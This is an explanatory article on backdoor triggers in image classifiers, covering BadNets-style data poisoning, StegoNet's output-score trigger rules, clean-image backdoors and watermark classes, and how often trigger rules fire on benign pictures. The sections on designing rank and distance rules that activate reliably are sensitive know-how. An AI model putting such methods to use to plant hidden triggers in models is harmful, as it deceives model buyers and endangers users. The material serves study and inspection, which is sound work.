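# Trigger rules in image classifiers and how their false activations are measured

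## How an image classifier reaches an answer and what a trigger is

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture it receives to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, frog or car. Whoever builds or alters the network can arrange for a chosen picture, pattern or object to set off a particular behaviour. Security researchers call this a trigger. The behaviour may be a wrong label or a separate action that another program takes after checking the network's output. Triggers sometimes fail, and ordinary pictures sometimes set off the behaviour by accident.

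### From pixels to a top class

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of computer vision lecture slides, gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel colour picture. Each pixel has three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the picture contains 1.44 million numbers. If the picture shows a cat and the camera moves, all of these numbers change even though the cat is the same. A classifier that compared pixels with a stored copy would therefore be nearly useless.

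What the network does instead is compute features, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a small network for handwritten digits in which the whole route is easy to trace:

- The picture is 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers.
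- Sixteen small filters, each a 5-by-5 grid of weights, slide across the picture and produce 16 maps of 24 by 24 numbers. Averaging neighbouring values shrinks each map to 12 by 12.
- Thirty-two more filters run over those maps, and a second round of averaging leaves 32 maps of 4 by 4.
- A further layer turns these into 512 features, and the last layer turns the features into ten numbers, one per digit.

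The network learns its filters during training, which adjusts the weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. In networks for real photographs, early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes.

The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit or output score. Each logit is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant. The Stanford slides give an example with a four-pixel picture, whose values of 56, 231, 24 and 2 go straight into the last layer. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. A logit can be negative or very large, and it means little except in comparison with the other logits for the same picture.

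To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function. For a picture with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ over $K$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. In another example from the slides, a picture of a cat gets a score of 3.2 for cat, and 5.1 and −1.7 for the two other classes:

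| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| Second class | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| Third class | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The classifier reports the class with the highest probability, called the top class, as its answer. Here the answer is wrong but has a fairly high probability, and the picture contains no trigger. Ordinary mistakes like this make false activations hard to study.

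Softmax preserves the order of the scores, because a larger logit has a larger exponential and softmax divides every exponential by the same total. The top class and the runner-up are therefore the same in logits and probabilities. Doubling all three logits above raises the top probability from 0.87 to 0.98, but adding 10 to each leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits thus carry information that the probabilities lose, which matters for rules that compare output scores.

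### Trigger, response and rule

Writers on this subject often use the word "trigger" for a whole chain of three steps, each of which can fail independently.

The trigger is something in the picture, such as a sticker on a road sign or a pair of sunglasses on a face. The response is how the network's features and logits change when it processes that picture. The trigger rule is the condition on the network's output that determines whether the behaviour happens, for instance "the top class is speed-limit sign".

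Some standard definitions cover both the change to the picture and the classifier's response. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *backdoor pattern* as any change to a data sample that sets off behaviour an adversary specified. Its example is a square of white pixels that brings about a chosen label. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger more formally, as a function that alters a picture only slightly and makes the network output the target label with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. This definition works well for the paper's proofs but is awkward for anyone who wants to count failures, because a sticker that works six times in ten would not count as a trigger.

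Gu and colleagues defined the trigger as a yes-or-no property of the input, and used a second function for the label that the altered network gives to inputs with that property. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses separate symbols for the trigger, the model and the target label. Keeping them separate is better for measurement. Neither work needs a separate symbol for the rule, because the classifier's usual practice of reporting its top class serves as the rule.

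In practice, a network may not respond to a trigger that a person can still see, such as a sticker. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) studied triggers with a fixed appearance and position, and showed that the attack becomes vulnerable when the trigger in a test picture does not match the one used in training. Abad and colleagues found that patterns quite unlike the original trigger can produce the same target label. A rule can also fire on the output for a plain photograph, when there is neither a trigger nor a planted response.

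### The stop sign of 2017

A backdoor is a planted response that makes a model give a chosen output when the trigger is present and otherwise lets it behave more or less normally. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes BadNets as the first backdoor attack carried out by tampering with training data. Later researchers have used sunglasses, earrings and natural reflections as triggers, but BadNets is still the easiest example to explain.

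Gu and colleagues studied the risk to people who pay someone else to train a network or who download a finished one. They took a system that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. By altering the training data, they produced versions that label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it carries a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The sticker was a yellow square for one version, a picture of a bomb for another and a flower for a third. Stop signs are the source class, the class whose pictures the trigger should affect. Speed-limit signs are the target class, the label that the backdoored network should give.

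| Network | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs labelled speed-limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell in all three networks, by 12 percentage points in the one with the bomb trigger. A buyer who checked only average accuracy would miss this drop and have little reason to refuse any of them.

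The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a related network, trained to give stickered signs a random wrong label, they examined the last convolutional layer, which is the final layer of sliding filters before the network produces a label. Three groups of neurons in that layer became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

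### Two settings for false activations

In the BadNets example, the wrong label is itself the backdoor behaviour. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is enough to make a car drive through an intersection, though it may not always do so. Most research on image backdoors studies this wrong-label setting. A real speed-limit sign labelled "speed-limit" poses no problem here because the label is correct.

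In the separate-action setting, other software checks the network's output and acts when that output satisfies a rule. The network's label may still be accurate. Liu and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *StegoNet* for malicious programs hidden in model files.

The difference changes what counts as a false activation. If the rule is "act whenever the top class is speed-limit sign", every ordinary speed-limit sign that the network labels correctly causes a false activation, and a better classifier will do this more reliably. In the wrong-label setting, a false activation occurs only when the network mislabels a benign picture.

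### Hits, misses and false activations

A benign input is an ordinary picture that nobody intends to set anything off. With that, four outcomes are possible in either setting:

| | Behaviour happens | Behaviour does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger input** | Hit | Miss |
| **Benign input** | False activation | Correct non-activation |

With the yellow square, about 90% of the stickered stop signs were hits and about 10% were misses. The network classified 87.8% of clean stop signs correctly, but the accuracy figures do not give the number of false activations, which are the clean stop signs it classified as speed-limit signs.

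Which row a picture belongs to depends on what the attacker intended, which can be quite specific. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a network whose trigger is a combination of two worn objects, such as a hat and a bow tie. The attack fooled the network 99.95% of the time when both objects were in the picture and 1.2% of the time when only one was. A person in a hat and no bow tie is a benign input, so the 1.2% is a false activation rate, equal to about 120 cases in 10,000 such pictures.

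An ordinary picture can receive the target label even if the trigger never occurs by chance. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary pictures and concluded that there would be no false positives. The check shows that no ordinary picture contains the trigger, but some could still receive the target label by mistake, since even the unaltered network misread about one digit in 200. If a clean "1" is classified as a "5", we can't tell from the label alone whether a planted response or an ordinary error produced it.

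Researchers use "false positive" to mean either a benign picture that sets off a backdoor, which is a false activation, or a clean model that an inspection tool wrongly flags as backdoored. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, uses the second meaning. It describes these false alarms as a major issue throughout the programme, and many of them turned out to be ordinary misclassifications.

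### Why inspectors care

False activations can reveal a planted trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found that backdoors that respond to worn objects can also be activated by similar-looking ones. An owner who notices odd results, perhaps while still testing the model, may look for the backdoor and remove it. But testing will probably miss a backdoor that responds to bandanas if nobody in the test pictures wears anything like one. Gu and colleagues similarly noted that validation pictures without the trigger were not enough to detect the attack on their digit networks.

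A false activation is also weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that networks often learn shortcuts on their own during training, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers can potentially exploit these much like deliberate backdoors. An inspector who finds a strange, repeatable error therefore has good reason to investigate further before concluding that someone planted it.

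The other concern is people who encounter a trigger without knowing about it. Reese and colleagues faced a trade-off when choosing triggers for text models. Random words made a narrow trigger, but readers were more likely to notice them. Common phrases were less noticeable, but people would use them innocently and set off the behaviour by accident. Images raise the same problem. Someone who sticks a yellow note on a stop sign as a joke doesn't know that the network in a passing car responds to yellow squares, and neither do the car's passengers.

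## Single-class triggers and why ordinary images set them off

The simplest trigger rule picks one class, $c$, and fires whenever $c$ is the network's top class. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the rule fires on a picture when

$$z_c > z_i \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

The rule depends only on whether $c$ has the highest logit. If $c$ is "frog", a picture with a logit of 9.1 for frog and 2.0 for the runner-up sets off the rule, and so does a picture with 3.1 for frog and 3.0 for the runner-up.

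In *StegoNet*, Liu and colleagues call this the classic single-class trigger and write that most backdoor work uses it. They treat it as a special case of the rank rule, which fires when several chosen scores are in a recorded order. Here the order has only one entry, the top score.

Because the rule uses only the top score, it usually still fires when a frog is photographed from another angle or in poor light. But it also fires on any other picture classified as a frog, not just the one chosen as the trigger.

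### How a picture ends up in class c

The network usually classifies a picture as $c$ because the picture shows a member of $c$, or something similar enough to match the network's features for $c$. This happens without tampering, so in the separate-action setting someone could choose a toy frog as the trigger and rely on the network's normal ability to recognise frogs.

Poisoned training data can have the same effect. An attacker adds falsely labelled pictures to the data or changes existing labels, and the network learns to associate a pattern or a particular image with $c$. Gu and colleagues used this method to make a network classify stop signs with stickers on them as speed-limit signs.

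Pictures can also be classified as $c$ through error, or because they are adversarial examples, which somebody has altered to fool a trained network that nobody poisoned. Reese and colleagues found adversarial examples hard to distinguish from backdoors, since in both cases a small change to a picture can produce a strong and repeatable wrong label. Their test team tried to make its models as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, which made the planted triggers easier to distinguish.

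A single-class rule fires in all of these cases, because the top class is the same in each.

### One photograph or a pattern as the key

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried planting both narrow and broad responses in face recognition networks, using about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They called whatever opens the backdoor the "key".

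In the narrow version, the key is one specific photograph. The network should give the target label to that photograph and to slight variations of it, such as those another camera might produce. Chen and colleagues simulated these variations by randomly shifting each colour value by up to 5 on a 0-to-255 scale. They ran the experiment ten times, each time testing the key and 20 new variations, and the network always gave the target label.

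In the broad version, the key is a pattern that can appear in many pictures. If the pattern is a pair of glasses, any face wearing them becomes a trigger input. Another pattern was a cartoon cat blended faintly over the whole picture. A pattern may produce the target label only some of the time. In one network, the cartoon did so 37% of the time at a blending strength of 10%, and 83% at 20%.

Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses, photographing five people from five angles in a pair of sunglasses and in a pair of reading glasses. With the sunglasses, two of the five people could fool the network in every photograph, and the other three never reached a 100% success rate. The reading glasses worked less well, though they fooled the network from at least one of the five angles for each person. So even with a broad key, the network misses some pictures that a person would say contain the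 trigger.

The researchers tried different photographs and different glasses to check that other keys did not work, and the network never gave the target label. They left out pictures whose true label was the target.

That exclusion matters for a single-class rule because the test set of 12,830 pictures held ten of each person, including the person whose name served as the target label. A network with about 97.8% accuracy will recognise nearly all ten of that person's pictures. A rule that fires when the network outputs the name will therefore fire on them too, whether the key is one photograph or a pair of glasses. Narrowing the key reduces the number of other people's pictures that can open the backdoor, but it doesn't stop the rule from firing on the target person's own pictures.

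### Which classes the trigger affects

Backdoors also differ in which images change label when the trigger appears. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides most earlier attacks into all-to-one and all-to-all. Reese and colleagues call all-to-one triggers "global" and those that work on only one source class "class-conditional".

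| Mapping | Effect of adding the trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One class to one | Pictures of the source class get the target label, and other pictures keep their correct label | A stickered stop sign becomes a speed-limit sign |
| All classes to one | Pictures of any class get the target label | Anyone in the chosen glasses becomes the same employee |
| All classes to all | Each class gets its own prescribed wrong label | A cat becomes a dog, and a dog becomes a frog |

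One network can contain several of these mappings. The US programme that Reese and colleagues describe built image classifiers with up to four triggers each. In one example, one trigger changes class 2 to class 3 and another changes class 5 to class 1. In a second example, class 2 becomes class 3 or class 4 depending on whether the picture contains a red or a blue polygon. The limit of four was practical, since more triggers meant more potential for accidental misclassification.

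Some of the programme's triggers had further conditions. A polygon might work only at the bottom left of an object, or only if it was red. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole picture, as a sepia filter does.

Whether a trigger is one-to-one or all-to-one matters most when it appears by chance. With ten equally common classes, a one-to-one trigger can mislead the network only on the 10% of pictures in the source class, while an all-to-one trigger can mislead it on the 90% outside the target class. Someone who sticks a yellow note on a random sign is therefore far more likely to set off an all-to-one backdoor.

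The choice of mapping makes little difference to how a single-class rule responds to ordinary images. A frog image without a trigger gets the label "frog" under all three mappings, so a rule for "frog" fires.

### How often the rule fires on benign pictures

The false-activation rate of a single-class rule follows from two sets of numbers. One is $P(k)$, the share of benign pictures that truly belong to class $k$. The other is $P(\text{top class is } c \mid k)$, the share of pictures from class $k$ that the network labels $c$. Multiplying the two gives the share of all benign pictures that come from class $k$ and end up in $c$. Adding this up over every class gives

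$$P(\text{fire} \mid \text{benign}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k) \; P(\text{top class is } c \mid k)$$

The term for $k = c$ covers the members of $c$ that the network labels correctly, and the other terms cover mistakes. Their sum is the share of benign pictures for which the network outputs $c$, so a tester can measure the rate without true labels or any knowledge of triggers, by running a representative set of benign pictures through the network and counting how often it outputs $c$.

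Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use the same sum in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* to work out how common each class is in new, unlabelled data. The table of values $P(\text{top class is } i \mid k)$ for every pair of classes is a form of confusion matrix. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), which builds on their method, notes that anyone with a labelled validation set can estimate this matrix.

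For a worked example, take ten equally common classes and a network that is right 80% of the time on each of them. Its mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Then

$$P(\text{fire} \mid \text{benign}) = 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.2}{9} = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10$$

The rule fires on 10% of benign pictures. With an accuracy of 99%, the calculation becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.01}{9} = 0.099 + 0.001 = 0.10$$

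The much better network has exactly the same false-activation rate. It recognises more of the real frogs, which adds 1.9 percentage points, and it mistakes fewer other animals for frogs, which removes 1.9 points. Under these assumptions the two effects always cancel. For $K$ equally common classes and an accuracy of $a$,

$$\frac{a}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K} \times \frac{1-a}{K-1} = \frac{a}{K} + \frac{1-a}{K} = \frac{1}{K}$$

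With 1,000 classes, the rate is therefore 0.1% at any accuracy.

Real networks make some mistakes more often than others. If a network often calls toads frogs, a rule for "frog" fires more often than $1/K$ and a rule for "toad" probably fires less often. But each picture has only one top class, so the rates for all $K$ classes add up to 1 and average $1/K$. For the same reason, the false-activation rate of a rule that accepts any of four target classes is the sum of the four classes' rates, or 40% in the ten-class example.

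Even an activation rate of 0.1% can mean a lot of activations. A camera that classifies one picture per second classifies 86,400 a day. The rule fires on about 86 of them at a rate of 0.1%, and on 8,640 at 10%.

The assumption that classes are equally common is also unrealistic. Lipton and colleagues remark that researchers often train vision systems on balanced classes, although real tasks rarely have them. They imagine a clinic that uses a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. For several months, the network predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients. In January, the same network predicts it for 5%, because the patients have changed. A rule that fired on "pneumonia" would then have a false-activation rate 50 times as high.

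A rate measured on a balanced test set may therefore be badly wrong where the network is used. If only the class frequencies differ there and the images within each class look the same, a tester can recompute the rate from the existing confusion matrix and the new frequencies. If the images look different, for example because the camera is worse, the tester has to measure the confusion matrix again.

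### When a correct label counts as an error

Liu and colleagues found that the single-class trigger scored poorly in their own tests, and they blamed benign pictures of the same class. In *StegoNet*, they describe this trigger as widely adopted in backdoor research. Their conclusion that the existing mechanism "cannot work well in StegoNet" applies only to StegoNet, not to backdoor triggers in general.

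Most backdoor research concerns the wrong-label setting, where a benign frog labelled "frog" is not a false activation. The term for $k = c$ therefore drops out of the sum:

$$P(\text{false activation} \mid \text{benign}) = \sum_{k \neq c} P(k) \; P(\text{top class is } c \mid k)$$

The two settings then give very different numbers for the same network, again with equally common classes and evenly spread mistakes:

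| Classes | Accuracy | A separate action follows the label | The wrong label is the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

In the wrong-label setting, a more accurate network has fewer false activations. In the separate-action setting, accuracy doesn't help at all.

Backdoor researchers generally leave pictures from the target class out of their counts, which fits the wrong-label setting. Huang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of non-target pictures that get the target label once they carry the trigger. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, likewise count only pictures whose original label is not the target. Chen and colleagues also left out the target person's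 own pictures when they tested wrong keys.

Leaving pictures of the target class out of the test is a sensible way to measure what a trigger does. If testers included them, a trigger that did nothing would seem to succeed on about 10% of pictures in a ten-class problem, because the network would label those pictures correctly. A trigger that worked on half the pictures from other classes would score 55% instead of 50%. The convention is less suitable for a rule that starts a separate action. It excludes the pictures that cause most false activations, so a published success rate of 99% doesn't measure how often such a rule would fire in ordinary use.

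However, the fact that an action follows from the label is not enough to decide whether an ordinary image has falsely activated the backdoor. Chen and colleagues discuss a building where face recognition has replaced the badge reader. The attacker wants the network to label them as an employee who has access to most rooms, because the door opens for that label. When the door opens for the real employee, the system has worked correctly, so it would be odd to call this a false activation of the backdoor.

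A single-class trigger is a problem when its action would be wrong for a genuine member of $c$. Opening a door for the employee is right, but an unrelated action that starts whenever a frog appears on camera is wrong for nearly every frog, since only one frog picture or toy frog was supposed to start it. Liu and colleagues studied cases like the frog, and their criticism of the single-class trigger is correct for those cases.

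### Rare classes, empty classes and confidence thresholds

In cases like that, there are several ways to lower the false-activation rate while keeping a single-class rule. Writing $q$ for the share of benign pictures that belong to $c$, $r$ for the share of those that the network recognises, and $f$ for the share of other pictures that it wrongly labels $c$, the sum becomes

$$P(\text{fire} \mid \text{benign}) = q\,r + (1-q)\,f$$

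Choosing a rare class makes $q$ small but does not reduce $f$. Making $q$ smaller helps at first, as the step from ten classes to 1,000 showed. But suppose that only one picture in 100,000 shows a member of $c$, and that the network mislabels one in 1,000 other pictures as $c$. The rule still fires on about 0.1% of benign pictures, almost all of them mislabeled, so choosing an even rarer class would hardly change the result.

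A class that is rare in a dataset may also be common where the classifier is used. Each person accounts for about 0.08% of the test pictures in Chen and colleagues' face dataset, but an employee might appear at an office door several times a day. As the pneumonia example shows, a class that is rare in August can be common in January.

In the extreme case, a class has no benign members, so $q$ is zero. Some methods for proving ownership of a network use such a class. The owner trains the network to give unusual answers to a secret set of pictures and can later use these answers, called a watermark, to show that a copy is theirs. *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class* (2021) describes a watermark that adds a class from outside the network's main task, such as "apple". The network should output "apple" only for the owner's key pictures.

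If the benign pictures include no real apples, only misclassifications can cause false activations, as when an ordinary picture gets its highest score for "apple". The formula then reduces to $f$, which a tester has to measure. A small test set may easily contain no such mistakes even if they occur in use.

The extra class is also easy to notice. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey of such methods, observes that anyone who knows the position of the new class can ignore it. An inspector can compare the number of outputs with the documented list of classes and would question a network with eleven outputs for a ten-class task. Using a listed class that never appears at a particular site, such as a polar bear at a car park, avoids this problem, but it fails if a picture of a polar bear appears there, for example on a visitor's T-shirt.

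A confidence threshold works differently. The rule fires only if $c$ is the top class and its probability is also above some value, $t$:

$$P(\text{fire} \mid \text{benign}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k) \; P(\text{top class is } c \text{ and } p_c > t \mid k)$$

Chen and colleagues used a probability threshold of 0.85, as security systems often do, and treated any prediction below it as "not sure". When the key was a single photograph, their backdoored network gave the target label a probability of almost 1.0, well above the threshold.

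A threshold removes uncertain mistakes, such as a blurred toad that gets 0.4 for frog and 0.35 for toad, but not confident ones. The cat in the earlier softmax example just passes, with a probability of 0.87 for the wrong class. More importantly, a good network is usually confident about clear pictures of real frogs. If 95% of all frog pictures pass the threshold, the rule in the ten-class example still fires on at least 9.5% of benign pictures.

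Raising the threshold further can also exclude pictures that contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign with a yellow note, and the network gave it the target label with 95% confidence. It would count as a hit at a threshold of 0.85 but a miss at 0.99. A threshold can separate trigger pictures from benign ones only if the network is more confident about the trigger pictures, and there is no general reason to expect this when the benign pictures are good examples of $c$.

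Combining an empty class with a threshold would probably give the lowest false activation rate, but an inspector could still find the extra output. If the class contains real objects, such as frogs, none of these changes lets the rule distinguish a chosen frog from other frogs, because both may have the same top class and probability.

### Natural features and lost accuracy

The wrong-label setting has a related problem when the trigger is something that ordinary pictures already contain. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong et al., 2024) studies attackers who can change some of the training labels but none of the pictures. They can't add a sticker to the pictures, so they need a feature that is already there. In the paper's simplest example, every training picture taken on a cloudy day has the label $c$, and the network may learn to associate clouds with $c$.

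In the experiments, the feature was a pattern of brightness in the bottom right corner, which about 5% of the training pictures happened to have. The researchers measured success separately on unaltered test pictures that had the feature naturally and on test pictures they had changed slightly to add it. Both groups excluded pictures that truly belonged to the target class.

| Data and network | Unaltered pictures with the feature | Pictures altered to have it |
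|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| Colour photographs, ResNet20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| Colour photographs, SimpleViT | 62.7% | 39.1% |

On the colour photographs, ordinary pictures set off the backdoor more reliably than pictures altered to trigger it. Rong and colleagues count activations by ordinary pictures as successes, since an attacker can pick out a suitable picture and submit it unchanged. If someone with no knowledge of the backdoor submits the same picture, the network responds in the same way, but the activation is false.

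The size of the problem is easy to estimate for ResNet20. The test set has 10,000 pictures in ten equal classes, and the target class was "frog". If the feature is as common in the test pictures as in the training pictures, about 450 of the 9,000 non-frog pictures have it. At a rate of 89.9%, about 400 of those get the label "frog". That would lower the network's clean accuracy, the share of benign test pictures it classifies correctly, by up to four percentage points. Rong and colleagues call the drop in accuracy "quite slight", which seems to understate a loss of that size.

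Xu and colleagues build on this result in a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They argue that because training and test pictures come from the same source, a similar proportion of both will share the feature behind the false labels. They conclude that the loss of accuracy is "directly proportional" to the share of training pictures with false labels. Averaged over six datasets, an earlier method with 10% false labels lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and their own method with 0.5% lowered it by 0.6 points.

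The argument is partly sound, but the loss also depends on the share of pictures with the feature that the network mislabels, which varied from 61% to 90% in the experiments of Rong and colleagues. The loss would be proportional to the number of false labels only if this share stayed the same. In the extended version of their paper, Xu and colleagues write that more false labels tend to go with a larger loss, and that the size of the loss depends on the rule the network has learned. This weaker claim fits the evidence better.

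These mislabelled pictures are false activations even in the wrong-label setting, because "frog" is the wrong label for a ship. They belong to the terms for $k \neq c$, so an ordinary accuracy test can reveal them. They also make the network output the target class too often. In the ResNet20 example, the share of test pictures labelled "frog" would rise from about 10% to 14%. A tester who knows that a tenth of the pictures show frogs could notice the excess, but on live pictures of unknown content, the same rise might just mean that more of them show frogs.

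## Rules that compare the network's output scores

The network gives every class a score, and two frog photographs with the same top class usually have different scores for cat, dog and truck. A rule that compares several scores can use these differences to tell the photographs apart, which a single-class rule cannot do.

*StegoNet* argues for reading the network's output instead of the picture because camera pictures of the same object vary a lot and the output is much smaller. A colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels contains 154,587 numbers, while a network for the 1,000 ImageNet classes produces only 1,000 scores.

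All the rules below use the scores of $k$ chosen classes, recorded by running the trigger picture through the network once. The recorded score of class $i$ is $r_i$, and a new picture's score for that class is $z_i$. The rules differ in how closely the new scores must resemble the recorded ones.

### Exact match

The strictest rule fires only if every chosen score equals its recorded value:

$$z_i = r_i \quad \text{for every chosen class } i$$

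*StegoNet* calls this the logits trigger and compares it to a lock and key. The recorded scores are the lock, and the trigger picture is meant to be the only key. The paper illustrates the difficulty with three scores:

| Score | Recorded | Observed later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.32 | +0.02 |

The paper calls these numbers logits, but each set adds up to 1, so they are probabilities. None of the three observed scores equals its recorded value, so the exact-match rule doesn't fire.

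False activations are hardly a concern with this rule, because four scores would have about 4.3 billion combinations even if each could take only 256 values. The problem is that the rule can miss the trigger object, since any new photograph of it changes the scores at least slightly.

The scores can change even when the picture file stays the same. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes running a fixed set of photo files through a classifier on five phones. The Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones produced one set of predictions and confidences, and the Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced another. The researchers suspected that the phones decoded JPEG files differently, and the differences disappeared with PNG files. A rule that requires an exact match to scores recorded on a Samsung phone could therefore miss its own trigger file on a Xiaomi phone.

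Processors can have a similar effect. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran an image classifier, compressed to 8-bit whole numbers, on several chips. Two chips that used different low-level routines for the integer arithmetic gave the same top class on only 958 to 965 of 1,000 pictures. Their scores can't all match exactly on the other 35 to 42 pictures, and probably don't on many more, because scores can change without changing the top class. Two chips with the same routine agreed on the top class for all 1,000 pictures, as did every pair of chips on which Shin tested the uncompressed 32-bit version.

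Shin also found that accuracy hardly changed from chip to chip, because the changed answers fixed mistakes about as often as they introduced them. A tester who compared only accuracy would not notice that a rule had stopped working.

### Match within a distance

The obvious remedy is to allow some tolerance, $\tau$. The rule then fires if no chosen score is further than $\tau$ from its recorded value:

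$$\lvert z_i - r_i \rvert \le \tau \quad \text{for every chosen class } i$$

With $\tau = 0$, this is the exact-match rule. In the *StegoNet* example, the largest change is 0.07, so the rule fires at a tolerance of 0.07 but not at 0.05. A tester could also combine the changes into one Euclidean distance, which here is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.088$, and compare that with $\tau$.

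A tolerance is meaningful only if we know whether it applies to probabilities or logits. A change of 0.07 is large for a probability but usually tiny for a logit. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a distance rule could fire on the probabilities but not on the logits for the same picture.

### Match of the order

The rank rule ignores the values and keeps only their order. If $c_1$ is the chosen class with the highest recorded score, $c_2$ the next and so on, the rule fires when

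$$z_{c_1} > z_{c_2} > \dots > z_{c_k}$$

In the example, the recorded order is first, third, second, because 0.50 > 0.30 > 0.20. The observed scores have the same order, 0.55 > 0.32 > 0.13, so the rank rule fires even though the exact-match rule did not. The confusion between logits and probabilities does not affect the rank rule, since softmax preserves order.

The rank rule also keeps working after some later changes to the model. Owners often calibrate a finished classifier, which means adjusting its output so that, for instance, about 80% of the answers given with a probability of 0.8 are correct. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant, which changes their values but not their order. Logits of 8, 5 and 4 might become 4, 2.5 and 2, which would stop an exact-match rule and most distance rules from working if they use the calibrated scores.

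*Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (Zhan and Shen, 2026) shows that some calibration methods can change the order of the scores. One earlier method is supposed to preserve the order but does not strictly enforce it. In a test on ImageNet, four of its ten fitted versions reversed the order of scores within a range that contained 32% to 55% of the test logits. These reversals were not visible in accuracy or calibration error. They could stop a rank rule that uses lower-ranked classes from working, even when the top class remained correct.

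A stricter version of the rank rule requires the chosen classes to be the network's top $k$ classes, in the recorded order:

$$z_{c_1} > z_{c_2} > \dots > z_{c_k} > z_j \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) uses $g(x)$ for the list of all labels for picture $x$, ranked by confidence, and $g^k(x)$ for the first $k$ entries. The stricter rule fires when $g^k(x) = \langle c_1, \dots, c_k \rangle$.

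With $k = 1$, the stricter version of the rule requires $z_{c_1} > z_j$ for every other class $j$, which is the single-class rule. The version that only compares the chosen scores with one another would fire on every picture, because there is only one chosen score.

*StegoNet* used four scores from a ten-class problem in its tests but does not specify whether those four also had to be the four highest. This requirement would greatly affect how often the rule fires by chance.

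### When the order is sure to hold

There is a simple guarantee for the rank rule. Let $m$ be the smallest gap between neighbouring scores in the recorded order. The order cannot change if every chosen score moves by less than half of that gap:

$$\lvert z_i - r_i \rvert < \frac{m}{2} \quad \text{for every chosen class } i$$

In the worst case, the higher of two neighbouring scores falls and the lower one rises. Each moves by less than $m/2$, so the gap between them shrinks by less than $m$. The gap started at $m$ or more, so the higher score stays ahead. For the stricter version, the gap between the last chosen class and the highest-scoring remaining class must also be at least $m$, and the remaining scores must move by less than $m/2$.

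In the *StegoNet* example, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so half the smallest gap is 0.05. The first score moved by exactly 0.05 and the second by 0.07, which breaks the condition. The order still held, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The second score was already the lowest and moved further down, so its gap to the third score grew from 0.10 to 0.19.

When only the size of the largest score change is known, the strict order of two scores is guaranteed only if that change is less than half the gap between them. If the second score had risen from 0.20 to 0.25 and the third had fallen from 0.30 to 0.25, they would have tied.

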